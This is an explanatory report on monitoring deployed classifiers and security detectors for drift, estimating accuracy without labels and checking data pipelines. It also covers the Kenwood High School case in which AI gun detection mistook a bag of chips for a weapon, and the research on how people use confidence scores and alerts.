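With ten numbers per image there are ten tests, and chance alone would often make one of them look significant. The team therefore divided the usual 5% significance level by ten and reported a change only if at least one test was significant at the resulting 0.5% level.

The best overall way to reduce the images was to use the classifier's own output, its probabilities for the ten classes. This suits a security team, which already has its detector's scores. The table shows how often a monitor using these probabilities detected a change in the images. Each row is an average over tests in which the change affected between 10% and 100% of the images concerned.

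| Change | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong random noise | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| Images altered to cause errors | 43% | 83% | 90% |
| Images of one class removed | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| Weak random noise | 3% | 10% | 10% |

Some of the changes the monitor detected did no harm. When a classifier was trained on objects photographed from one side and tested on the other, the monitor reported a clear difference, but accuracy didn't suffer. The standard training and test sets of the MNIST digits are supposed to come from the same source, but the monitor found a difference even there, with the sixes in the training set leaning slightly to the right.

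Security data makes both problems worse. Suppose a team compares the scores from two days with a million events each. At the 5% level, the test reacts to a gap of about

$$1.36\sqrt{\frac{2}{1{,}000{,}000}} \approx 0.19\%.$$

If 50 attackers switch to a technique that the detector misses, they can change the cumulative shares by at most 50 in a million, or 0.005%, which is nearly 40 times too small for the monitor to detect. But a harmless software update that clearly changes the scores of 1% of events would trigger the monitor at once. Collecting more data won't help much, because the test would need about 1.5 billion events on each side to detect the attackers, and at that size many harmless changes would also trigger it.

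An attack can also leave the scores unchanged. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a change can go unnoticed when different inputs are reduced to the same few numbers. They consider this very unlikely unless someone causes it deliberately, and they do not offer their method as a defense against determined attackers.

To find out whether a change is harmful, researchers trained a second classifier to distinguish new images from old ones, then checked the detector's accuracy on the images the second classifier rated most clearly new. Only those images need labels, far fewer than a full check would require. This would be a good way for a security team to choose events for a risk-based audit, because it selects events by how new they look instead of by the detector's score.

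### Monitors that try to ignore harmless change

Newer monitors try to react only to changes that damage the detector. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) does this by measuring disagreement between versions of the same network. Its method, D3M, gives the network a last layer that can produce many slightly different versions of its verdicts. The monitor takes many samples of familiar data and records, for each sample, the highest share of inputs on which any one version disagrees with the normal verdict. These values establish the usual range, and the monitor raises an alarm if the share for new data exceeds, for example, 90% of them.

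On three datasets where the change was known to reduce accuracy, D3M raised an alarm in 69% to 99% of tests with 50 inputs, and in 38% to 89% with 10 inputs. A monitor based on the classifier's outputs, like the one Rabanser and colleagues favored, raised an alarm in 12% to 87% of tests with 50 inputs. D3M's results varied a lot between runs, especially on the smallest dataset. In a test on hospital records, the patients changed over the years but the model's predictions stayed about as good, and D3M rarely raised an alarm.

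The method works if versions of the model disagree more where the model errs. The versions in D3M differ only in the last layer and mostly agreed, so the researchers had to add randomness to the verdicts. If the layers they share represent a new attack as similar to harmless input, every version is likely to pass it. At an alarm level of 10%, a monitor that checks once a day would also raise a false alarm about every ten days.

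### Why accuracy can't be read from unlabeled data

A team would like to know the detector's current error rate, but a drift monitor can only show that something has changed. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that no method can calculate that rate from unlabeled data without an assumption about how the data has changed.

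Suppose a detector flags every compressed file. Half of the files in its training data were malicious. The compressed files included 90% of the malicious ones and 30% of the harmless ones, so 60% of all the training files were compressed. This month, only 42% of files are compressed. Each of the last three rows is enough on its own to explain the whole drop.

| Situation | Malicious files | Recall | Precision of alerts | Errors |
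|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 50% | 90% | 75% | 20% |
| Fewer compressed files, with the same risk for each type | 39% | 81% | 75% | 18% |
| Less malware, otherwise unchanged | 20% | 90% | 43% | 26% |
| Malware authors compress fewer files | 50% | 54% | 64% | 38% |

The team can't tell from the files whether the detector has become slightly better or almost twice as bad. Collecting more unlabeled files would only make the 42% figure more precise.

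The second row assumes covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes while the probability that a given input is a threat, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. The third assumes label shift, meaning that the base rate of threats changes while the distribution of inputs within each class, $p(x \mid y)$, stays the same. Garg and colleagues show that the error rate can be calculated under either assumption, but a method that is right under one is wrong under the other. In general, the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be determined only if the assumptions fix $p(y \mid x)$ for the new data, and a team that knew $p(y \mid x)$ could already build the best possible detector.

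### How well the estimates work anyway

Garg and colleagues nevertheless propose a practical method, average thresholded confidence (ATC). It uses labeled data to set a confidence threshold $t$ so that the share of cases below $t$ equals the model's error rate. The share of new cases below $t$ is then the estimated error rate on the new data. For example, if a model gets 8% of the labeled cases wrong and 8% of its verdicts on them have a confidence below 0.7, then $t$ is 0.7. If 15% of next month's verdicts fall below 0.7, the estimated error rate is 15%.

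They compared ATC with two simpler estimates. One uses the model's average confidence as its accuracy. The other trains two networks and uses the share of inputs on which the two disagree as the error rate. The table gives each estimate's average distance from the true accuracy, in percentage points, after temperature scaling.

| New data | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
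| New collections of ImageNet photographs | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Toxic online comments | 11.0 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| Unfamiliar subgroups of known classes, four datasets | 22–30 | 21–30 | 7–18 |

ATC was the best in every row, but it was much less accurate for unfamiliar subgroups, such as new kinds of animal within a known class. New malware families are likewise subgroups of the known class "malware". An attack that passes with a confidence of 0.98 also stays above $t$, so it does not raise the estimated error.

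The disagreement estimate depends on how many errors the networks share. With two classes, they disagree when exactly one is wrong. If each has an error rate $e$ and both are wrong in a share $j$ of cases, the disagreement rate is

$$2(e - j).$$

This equals $e$ only if they share half of their errors. With an error rate of 10%, the estimate would be 18% if the errors were independent and 0% if they were completely shared.

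Recent methods still need assumptions. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, a 2025 doctoral thesis, says that measuring a loss of performance without labels is well known to be impossible unless one makes further assumptions. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) estimates a new base rate by assuming that each class looks the same as before, but this assumption fails when attackers change their technique. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) uses the mix of classes in the training data as a fixed reference. Most of its error estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true values. But a fixed reference may suit radar better than malware detection, where training sets are often half malicious and real traffic almost never is.

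A team also can't simply pick the assumption that fits its data, because the type of shift is generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabeled data (*Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift*, 2026).

### Adding a few labels

A small number of true labels can replace these assumptions. Sahoo and colleagues, whose toxicity classifier fell to chance level while its average confidence stayed at 0.73, recommend testing on labeled data whenever the underlying model changes. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, make the labels go further by combining them with labels from another model. In its simplest form, their estimate of the error rate is

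$$\hat{R} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \tilde{e}_j}_{\text{unlabeled cases}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (e_i - \tilde{e}_i)}_{\text{correction}},$$

where $\tilde{e}$ is 1 if the other model considers the verdict wrong, and $e$ is 1 if it really is wrong. Suppose a language model considers 1% of 10,000 verdicts wrong. On another 500, it considers 1.4% wrong, but analysts find that 3% are. The corrected estimate is 1% + 1.6% = 2.6%. It is right on average even if the language model is poor, since a poor model only makes it less precise.

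The monitor raises an alarm once it is confident that the average error rate since deployment exceeds the original rate by more than a set tolerance. Zhang, Cai and colleagues prove a limit on false alarms without assumptions about the type of shift. This limit doesn't guarantee a prompt alarm after a harmful change. Suppose the tolerance is two percentage points, and the error rate is 1% for 100 weeks and then jumps to 5%. The average since deployment passes 3% only after another 100 weeks, even if the team knows every error rate exactly. Restarting the average regularly would shorten the delay. For very rare attacks, a few hundred labels would almost never include a miss, so the correction would lack the data it needs.

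### Checking that the data arrives

Sometimes the data changes because a program has stopped delivering it. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows how wrong performance estimates made without labels can be when such a fault is treated as a real change. The paper tests a model that predicts which users will leave a music streaming service. In one test, users really became less active. In another, a simulated lookup failure set the recorded activity of half the users to zero. The table gives the error in the estimated F1 score for a method that assumes the users changed, a method that assumes only their records changed, and a guess that performance stayed the same.

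| What happened | Guess of no change | Method assuming changed users | Method assuming changed records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Lookup failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well only when its assumption was right, and when both changes occurred, the guess of no change beat them both.

Leest and colleagues propose recording how the software produced each input. They list six kinds of fault that such records reveal. The security examples here are hypothetical.

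| What to record | Fault it reveals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a field was empty before the software filled it | Missing field | A sender's reputation replaced by zero |
| Whether a lookup found a match | Failed lookup | Logins no longer linked to an employee |
| Age of the stored data | Outdated copy | Last week's list of malicious addresses |
| Time of the latest event included | Delay | The last ten minutes of failed logins left out |
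| Original values beside the converted ones | Changed conversion | An alert category mapped to the wrong number |
| Version of the processing program | Partial update | Half of the sensors counting events differently |

The team then reproduced the known faults in older, labeled data, adjusted for changes in the users and measured the model's performance on the result. This generally gave better estimates than accounting for only one kind of change. With missing data in the streaming example, the average error in estimated accuracy was 3.0 percentage points, compared with 13.5 when assuming no change. The researchers had introduced the faults themselves and gave the method information about them, which makes the task easier than in practice. Even so, the method missed a sharp loss of performance in one week, when the share of departing users nearly doubled.

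The size of a fault poorly predicted its harm. In one week, user profile lookups failed for many users, but fixing them would have helped little, while correcting a changed payment category would have helped most. A security team can measure the effect of losing a field in the same way, by deleting the field from labeled attacks and counting how many the detector still catches.

These records exist only for inputs that arrive, so the team can look for missing inputs by counting the records from each source. A server that normally sends 1,000 an hour practically never sends none by chance, but one that averages two an hour does so in about 14% of hours. If each server also sends a test record every five minutes, a lack of records points to a fault on either one. Numbering the records reveals partial losses, such as the 15 missing failed logins that kept a rule below its limit of 20. The team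 can also count outputs. If every alert should produce one verdict, comparing the number of alerts and verdicts reveals a mismatch within minutes when a triage system returns empty forms.

Planted tests can check the entire path from the login server to the analyst's screen. If a test account produces 30 failed logins every night, an alert should follow every night. If no alert appears, the team knows that something along that path has failed, even if none of its other checks covers that fault.

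## Reporting confidence to the people who act on it

A planted test can show that an alert reaches somebody's screen, but not whether that person will interpret the alert correctly or pass on what they know about it. At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, safety staff recognized a false alarm within two minutes, but armed police still came.

### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

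On the evening of October 20, 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting outside the school with three friends after football practice. He had a bag of Doritos. Omnilert's software flagged him as possibly holding a firearm, and the company's monitoring staff approved the alert. According to The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*, an Omnilert spokesperson blamed the lighting, the bag's coloring and the way Allen held it, and said that most people would still take the object for a gun. Allen said it looked like a bag of chips in the image police showed him.

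Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a member of the county police had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23 in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. (CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* puts the cancellation after the search, which contradicts this timeline.)

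According to the students' later lawsuit, as summarized by Simpson (2026) in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, at least six police cars then pulled up, and eight officers, several with guns drawn, ran toward the boys. The officers handcuffed and searched all four and found no weapon.

Each person in the chain had different information:

| Recipient | What they had | What they did |
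|---|---|---|
| Omnilert's monitoring staff | An image | Approved the alert |
| District safety staff | The image, a short video and the camera's location | Cancelled the alert |
| Principal | A text message linking to the video, then a separate cancellation text | Overlooked the cancellation and contacted the resource officer |
| School resource officer | The principal's message and, according to the lawsuit, a screenshot | Called the precinct |
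| Responding officers | A report of a person with a weapon and, according to the lawsuit, the picture | Detained and searched the students |

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner reported that fifteen people had received the notification, five from the school system and ten from the police. Only the district's safety department was supposed to validate or cancel an alert, and the others received it for information. The principal had opened the link on a phone and enlarged the image. According to the inspector general's report, zooming in this way could cause a user to overlook the cancellation text. The principal told investigators that she noticed the text only after she had watched the video, tried to contact safety staff and heard from police that they had cleared the grounds.

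The cancellation was a second message and did not change the first. Anyone who opened the original link still saw a suspected gun, and a screenshot of that image carried no record of the cancellation. If the link had opened a page showing the alert's current status beside the picture, the principal would have seen "cancelled" before she could forward anything. The inspector general recommended a step in this direction, asking staff to use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. The report also recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts and holding training twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained administrators and police in November. It had claimed that it trained principals before switching the system on, but it gave investigators no attendance records.

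Reducing the number of recipients matters because the district loses control of alert notifications once police are involved, according to the inspector general's findings reported in WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. Doubt can also disappear as people pass a message on. The principal had written that the object "might not" be a weapon, according to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which relays an Ars Technica article. If so, her doubt had disappeared by the time officers responded to a report of a person with a weapon.

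The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software analyzes objects, not a person's race or gender. Allen's grandfather disputes this. All four students are Black, and he questions whether the principal would have contacted police about white students. The finding makes it unlikely that race was an explicit input, but determining whether false alarms are more common for some groups would require counting alerts by group.

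### The lawsuit and the replies

The students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board, the principal and several officials and officers on November 17, 2026. They allege negligence, false arrest and unreasonable search, and want the court to stop the schools from using Omnilert until training and procedures improve. No court has ruled on the claims. Their lawyer told WMAR-2 News that the principal "overrides the cancellation" (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*), but the district had said she didn't know about it. Whether she saw it in time is a central factual dispute, because overruling a review and never learning its result call for different remedies.

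Omnilert had said in 2025 that its system "operated as designed", according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. In its reply to the lawsuit, the company apologized to the students and said it sends anything that could be a firearm to people for review, because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. It added that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The school district and the police declined to comment.

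### What "90 percent" could mean

According to the complaint described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, the alert carried a confidence rating of 90%. A reader would probably take this as a 90% chance that the student had a gun. But the district had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. The rating can't have been the probability of a threat unless alerts rated 90% were far more reliable than the rest.

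The confidence score may have measured how closely the object resembled the guns in the training data, or Omnilert may have calibrated it on data in which guns were far more common than they are in schools.

The 1% figure does not show that the other 99% of alerts were false positives, because an alert about a police officer's gun would be a correct detection that needs no police response. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* nevertheless reads the figure that way, and WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* attributes the same reading to the lawsuit. The true share of false positives may still be close to 99%, even if each camera rarely produces one. The students' lawyer speaks of 12 a day in the county, which would be about one every two years for each of the 9,500 cameras in the inspector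 general's report.

### Five ways to report a verdict

A system can report its verdict in several forms. The wording in this table is invented:

| Form | Example | What the recipient can decide | An area no camera covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | "Gun detected" | Whether to follow a fixed rule | No alert, as in a clear area |
| Percentage | "About 1% of alerts like this show a real threat" | Whether the risk justifies a response | No figure, as in a clear area |
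| Band | "Low: confirm before calling police" | Which prepared procedure to follow | No band, as in a clear area |
| Reason | "Object extends past the fingers at hip height" | What to look for in the image | No reason, as in a clear area |
| "Could not assess" | "Cafeteria: no monitored view" | Whether to check some other way | Marked as unseen |

A percentage is useful only if the person reading it knows which event it refers to. The same picture can be "90% similar to a gun" and "1% likely to need police". With the second figure, a dispatcher could weigh the danger of ignoring a gun against the danger of sending armed officers to a child. If the system reports only a verdict, the vendor has already made that decision by choosing a threshold the dispatcher can't see.

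Bands such as "low" and "high" are quicker to read than numbers, but people disagree about what the words mean. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, found that readers took "very likely" to mean a probability well below the 90% the panel intended. Printing the range beside the words brought readers' interpretations closer to the panel's definition. A security band could also include its measured error rate, for example "low (0–2% real)".

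Including the reason for an alert helps when the recipient has information the system lacks. A coach who had just handed out chips could have dismissed the Kenwood alert at once if it had described a flat object in the student's hand. But the reason has to reflect what the detector measured, because language models can write explanations for wrong verdicts that are as plausible as those for correct ones.

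Confidence reports don't help with areas the system never examined, so a dashboard also needs a "could not assess" status, separate from the status for areas the software examined without finding anything. Omnilert told Undark that no camera running gun detection had a view of the gun at Antioch High School. If that is correct, a principal who saw the cafeteria marked as unexamined could have turned on more cameras or posted a guard.

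Software can report only the obstacles to detection that somebody has taught it to recognize, such as a disconnected camera, a dark picture or a person too far away. If someone had a gun under a jacket, the system would still mark the area "examined, nothing found". The label should say "no visible gun" rather than "safe", because the camera can't establish that the area is safe.

### When people rely on the machine

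People who receive a verdict may stop looking for evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had 80 students do simulated flight tasks, some with a computer that alerted them to events and recommended actions. Students with the computer missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. When the computer gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it 65% of the time, although their instruments showed that it was wrong.

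Experts are also prone to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast images with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main test wrong. Among the least experienced radiologists, accuracy was about 80% with a correct suggestion and 20% with a wrong one. For the most experienced, it fell from 82% to 46%. These studies concern pilots' tasks and medicine, so the size of the effect may differ for security staff. District staff at Kenwood rejected an alert that Omnilert's own reviewers had approved, but in the wrongful arrests that followed face searches, detectives accepted the software's wrong matches.

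### When real threats are rare

Automation bias tends to make reviewers accept false alarms, while the rarity of real threats tends to make them dismiss real ones. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's search experiment, the share of targets people missed rose to 16% when 10% of the images contained one, and to 30% when 1% did. People who almost never find a target stop searching sooner and are quicker to answer that nothing is there.

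Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that many of these misses happened because people had got used to pressing the "absent" key and pressed it by mistake. When volunteers could correct their last answer, the effect largely disappeared. In later experiments with more complex images, including simulated luggage, the effect persisted even when corrections were allowed, so hasty keystrokes don't fully explain it.

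Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 breast images with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists reviewed the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. In *Prevalence Effects in Newly Trained Airport Checkpoint Screeners* (2013), Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues tested 125 new screeners on simulated bags. The screeners found a larger share of threats when half the bags contained one than when at most 5% did. A short session with many threats and immediate feedback improved their performance in the next low-threat session, which supports the use of planted images at airports.

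A person who checks gun alerts in Baltimore County sees a threat that needs police in fewer than one alert in a hundred, about as rarely as the volunteers in the hardest condition. If reviewers missed 30% of real guns, software that flagged 95% of visible guns would produce a confirmed alert for only

$$0.95 \times 0.70 \approx 67\%$$

of them. Nobody has published such a figure for gun alerts, and a reviewer who sees one enlarged object has an easier task than someone searching a cluttered bag. But a vendor's test of the software alone would not reveal any loss at this step.

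### Alert fatigue

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 practitioners in security operations centers and interviewed 21. The practitioners described checking alerts as tedious work that can lead to burnout and eventually to paying less attention. Many of the alerts they called false were what the study terms benign triggers, in which the tool correctly detects an event that is legitimate in that company, such as an administrator running a scan. Higher confidence in the detection would not help analysts with these alerts. They need context, such as whether the scan was scheduled. The study relied on self-reports and didn't measure how many attacks tired analysts missed.

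In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate on Analyst Performance*, Layman and Roden (2023) asked one group of participants to judge simulated alerts of which 50% were false, and another group to judge alerts of which 86% were false. The second group's median precision was 47% lower, and its members took 40% longer. The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of real attacks they recognized.

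The loss of precision doesn't prove that false alarms made anybody's judgment worse. Suppose analysts in both groups recognize 80% of attacks and 80% of false alarms. When half the alerts are false, 80% of those they classify as attacks are real. When 86% are false, the share is

$$\frac{0.14 \times 0.8}{0.14 \times 0.8 + 0.86 \times 0.2} \approx 39\%,$$

which is 51% lower with no change in skill. The base rate alone could therefore explain the whole drop. The extra time is better evidence of a burden, and a short experiment can't reproduce the effect of months on the job.

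### Does calibrated confidence improve decisions?

If a system's confidence figure is accurate, people should rely on the system when the figure is high and think for themselves when it is low. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested this in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, where volunteers predicted people's incomes with a model's help. Those who saw the model's confidence followed its predictions more selectively, but their decisions were no more accurate overall. The cases where the model's confidence was low were also hard for the volunteers, so they had little to add. A security analyst who can search other logs may do better, because the extra information doesn't come from the model.

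*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) reports that, in four tasks with hundreds of participants, people made better final decisions when the system displayed more confidence than was justified, evidently because they otherwise gave its advice too little weight. Overstating confidence would be dangerous in security, where missed attacks already tend to carry high confidence. But the result does show that testing a system's calibration is not enough, and that the decisions people make with it need to be tested separately.

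In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) say few studies have examined how such displays affect analysts' decisions. Their January proposal would show analysts a calibrated probability, a label for how uncertain it is, and a recommendation based on the cost of each type of error. The recommendation follows the same rule as the decision to send police to a possible gun, so the threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. If a miss is ten times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09. Unlike Chow's rule, this rule does not include a third option to refer the case.

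The evidence comes from a simulation. Chowdhury and Tanvir trained two standard classifiers on UNSW-NB15, a public collection of network traffic, and treated each record as an alert. Fixed rules stood in for analysts:

| Simulated display | Rule standing in for the analyst |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | Escalate at an uncalibrated score of 0.5 or more |
| Uncalibrated confidence | Escalate at an uncalibrated score of 0.7 or more |
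| Calibrated confidence, uncertainty label and recommendation | Escalate at a calibrated probability of 0.09 or more |

The paper concludes that misleading confidence displays significantly increase misses and that its own display reduces cost by orders of magnitude. The direction of both results follows largely from the choice of thresholds. Raising a threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 can only close more alerts, and lowering it to 0.09 will usually catch more attacks. The comparison also changes calibration and threshold together, so it can't show how much calibration contributed. More than half of the records in the standard test set are attacks, so the results greatly understate the cost of generous escalation in practice.

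The uncertainty label has no effect on the simulated decisions. It marks probabilities from 0.45 to 0.55 as highly uncertain, and a safety rule escalates such alerts even if they fall below the escalation threshold. But that threshold is 0.09, so all of these alerts would be escalated anyway. An alert scored at 0.08, just below the threshold, is labeled "low uncertainty", and so is an attack scored at 0.02. The paper includes a plan for a study with human analysts, which would be the first real test of whether the display helps them.

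### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give the organizations that use them instructions stating the system's accuracy, the metrics used to measure it and any known circumstances that could affect it. Where applicable, the instructions must also help users interpret the output. Article 14 requires providers to design the systems so that people can oversee them, disregard their output and stop them. The people overseeing a system must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, a tendency to rely too much on the system's output.

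For systems that identify people at a distance, such as face searches, Article 14 also prohibits acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law allows exceptions in policing and border control. A rule requiring confirmation works only if nobody can act without it. Baltimore County already required its safety staff to validate an alert before police responded, but the principal's call bypassed them.

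Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout a system's life but sets no minimum. It repeats that the instructions must declare the accuracy level. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operation. A detector that retrains on its own mistaken "clean" verdicts has this kind of feedback loop.

These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include many forms of face recognition, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products already subject to EU safety law. Annex III doesn't name weapon detection. Under the Act's recitals, components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components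 of critical infrastructure, so many malware detectors and triage systems will probably fall outside these articles.

A declared accuracy figure can also hide the information a buyer needs most, such as how many guns the software misses. Suppose a vendor tests gun detection on 10,000 images, 100 of which show a gun, and declares an accuracy of 99%. The software may have missed all 100 guns and raised no false alarms, or missed five and raised 95. Separate figures for recall and false positives would distinguish these cases, but only for the test images. A school would still not know how many of its own alerts will be real, how confident the software is when it misses a gun, or how often reviewers reject a correct alert.

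The duty to describe circumstances that affect accuracy could partly fill this gap, since a provider might have to disclose that recall drops beyond a certain distance or in poor light. But that warning would be in the instructions, and Article 13 doesn't expressly require the system to indicate, for each verdict, whether the person on camera was too far away to judge.
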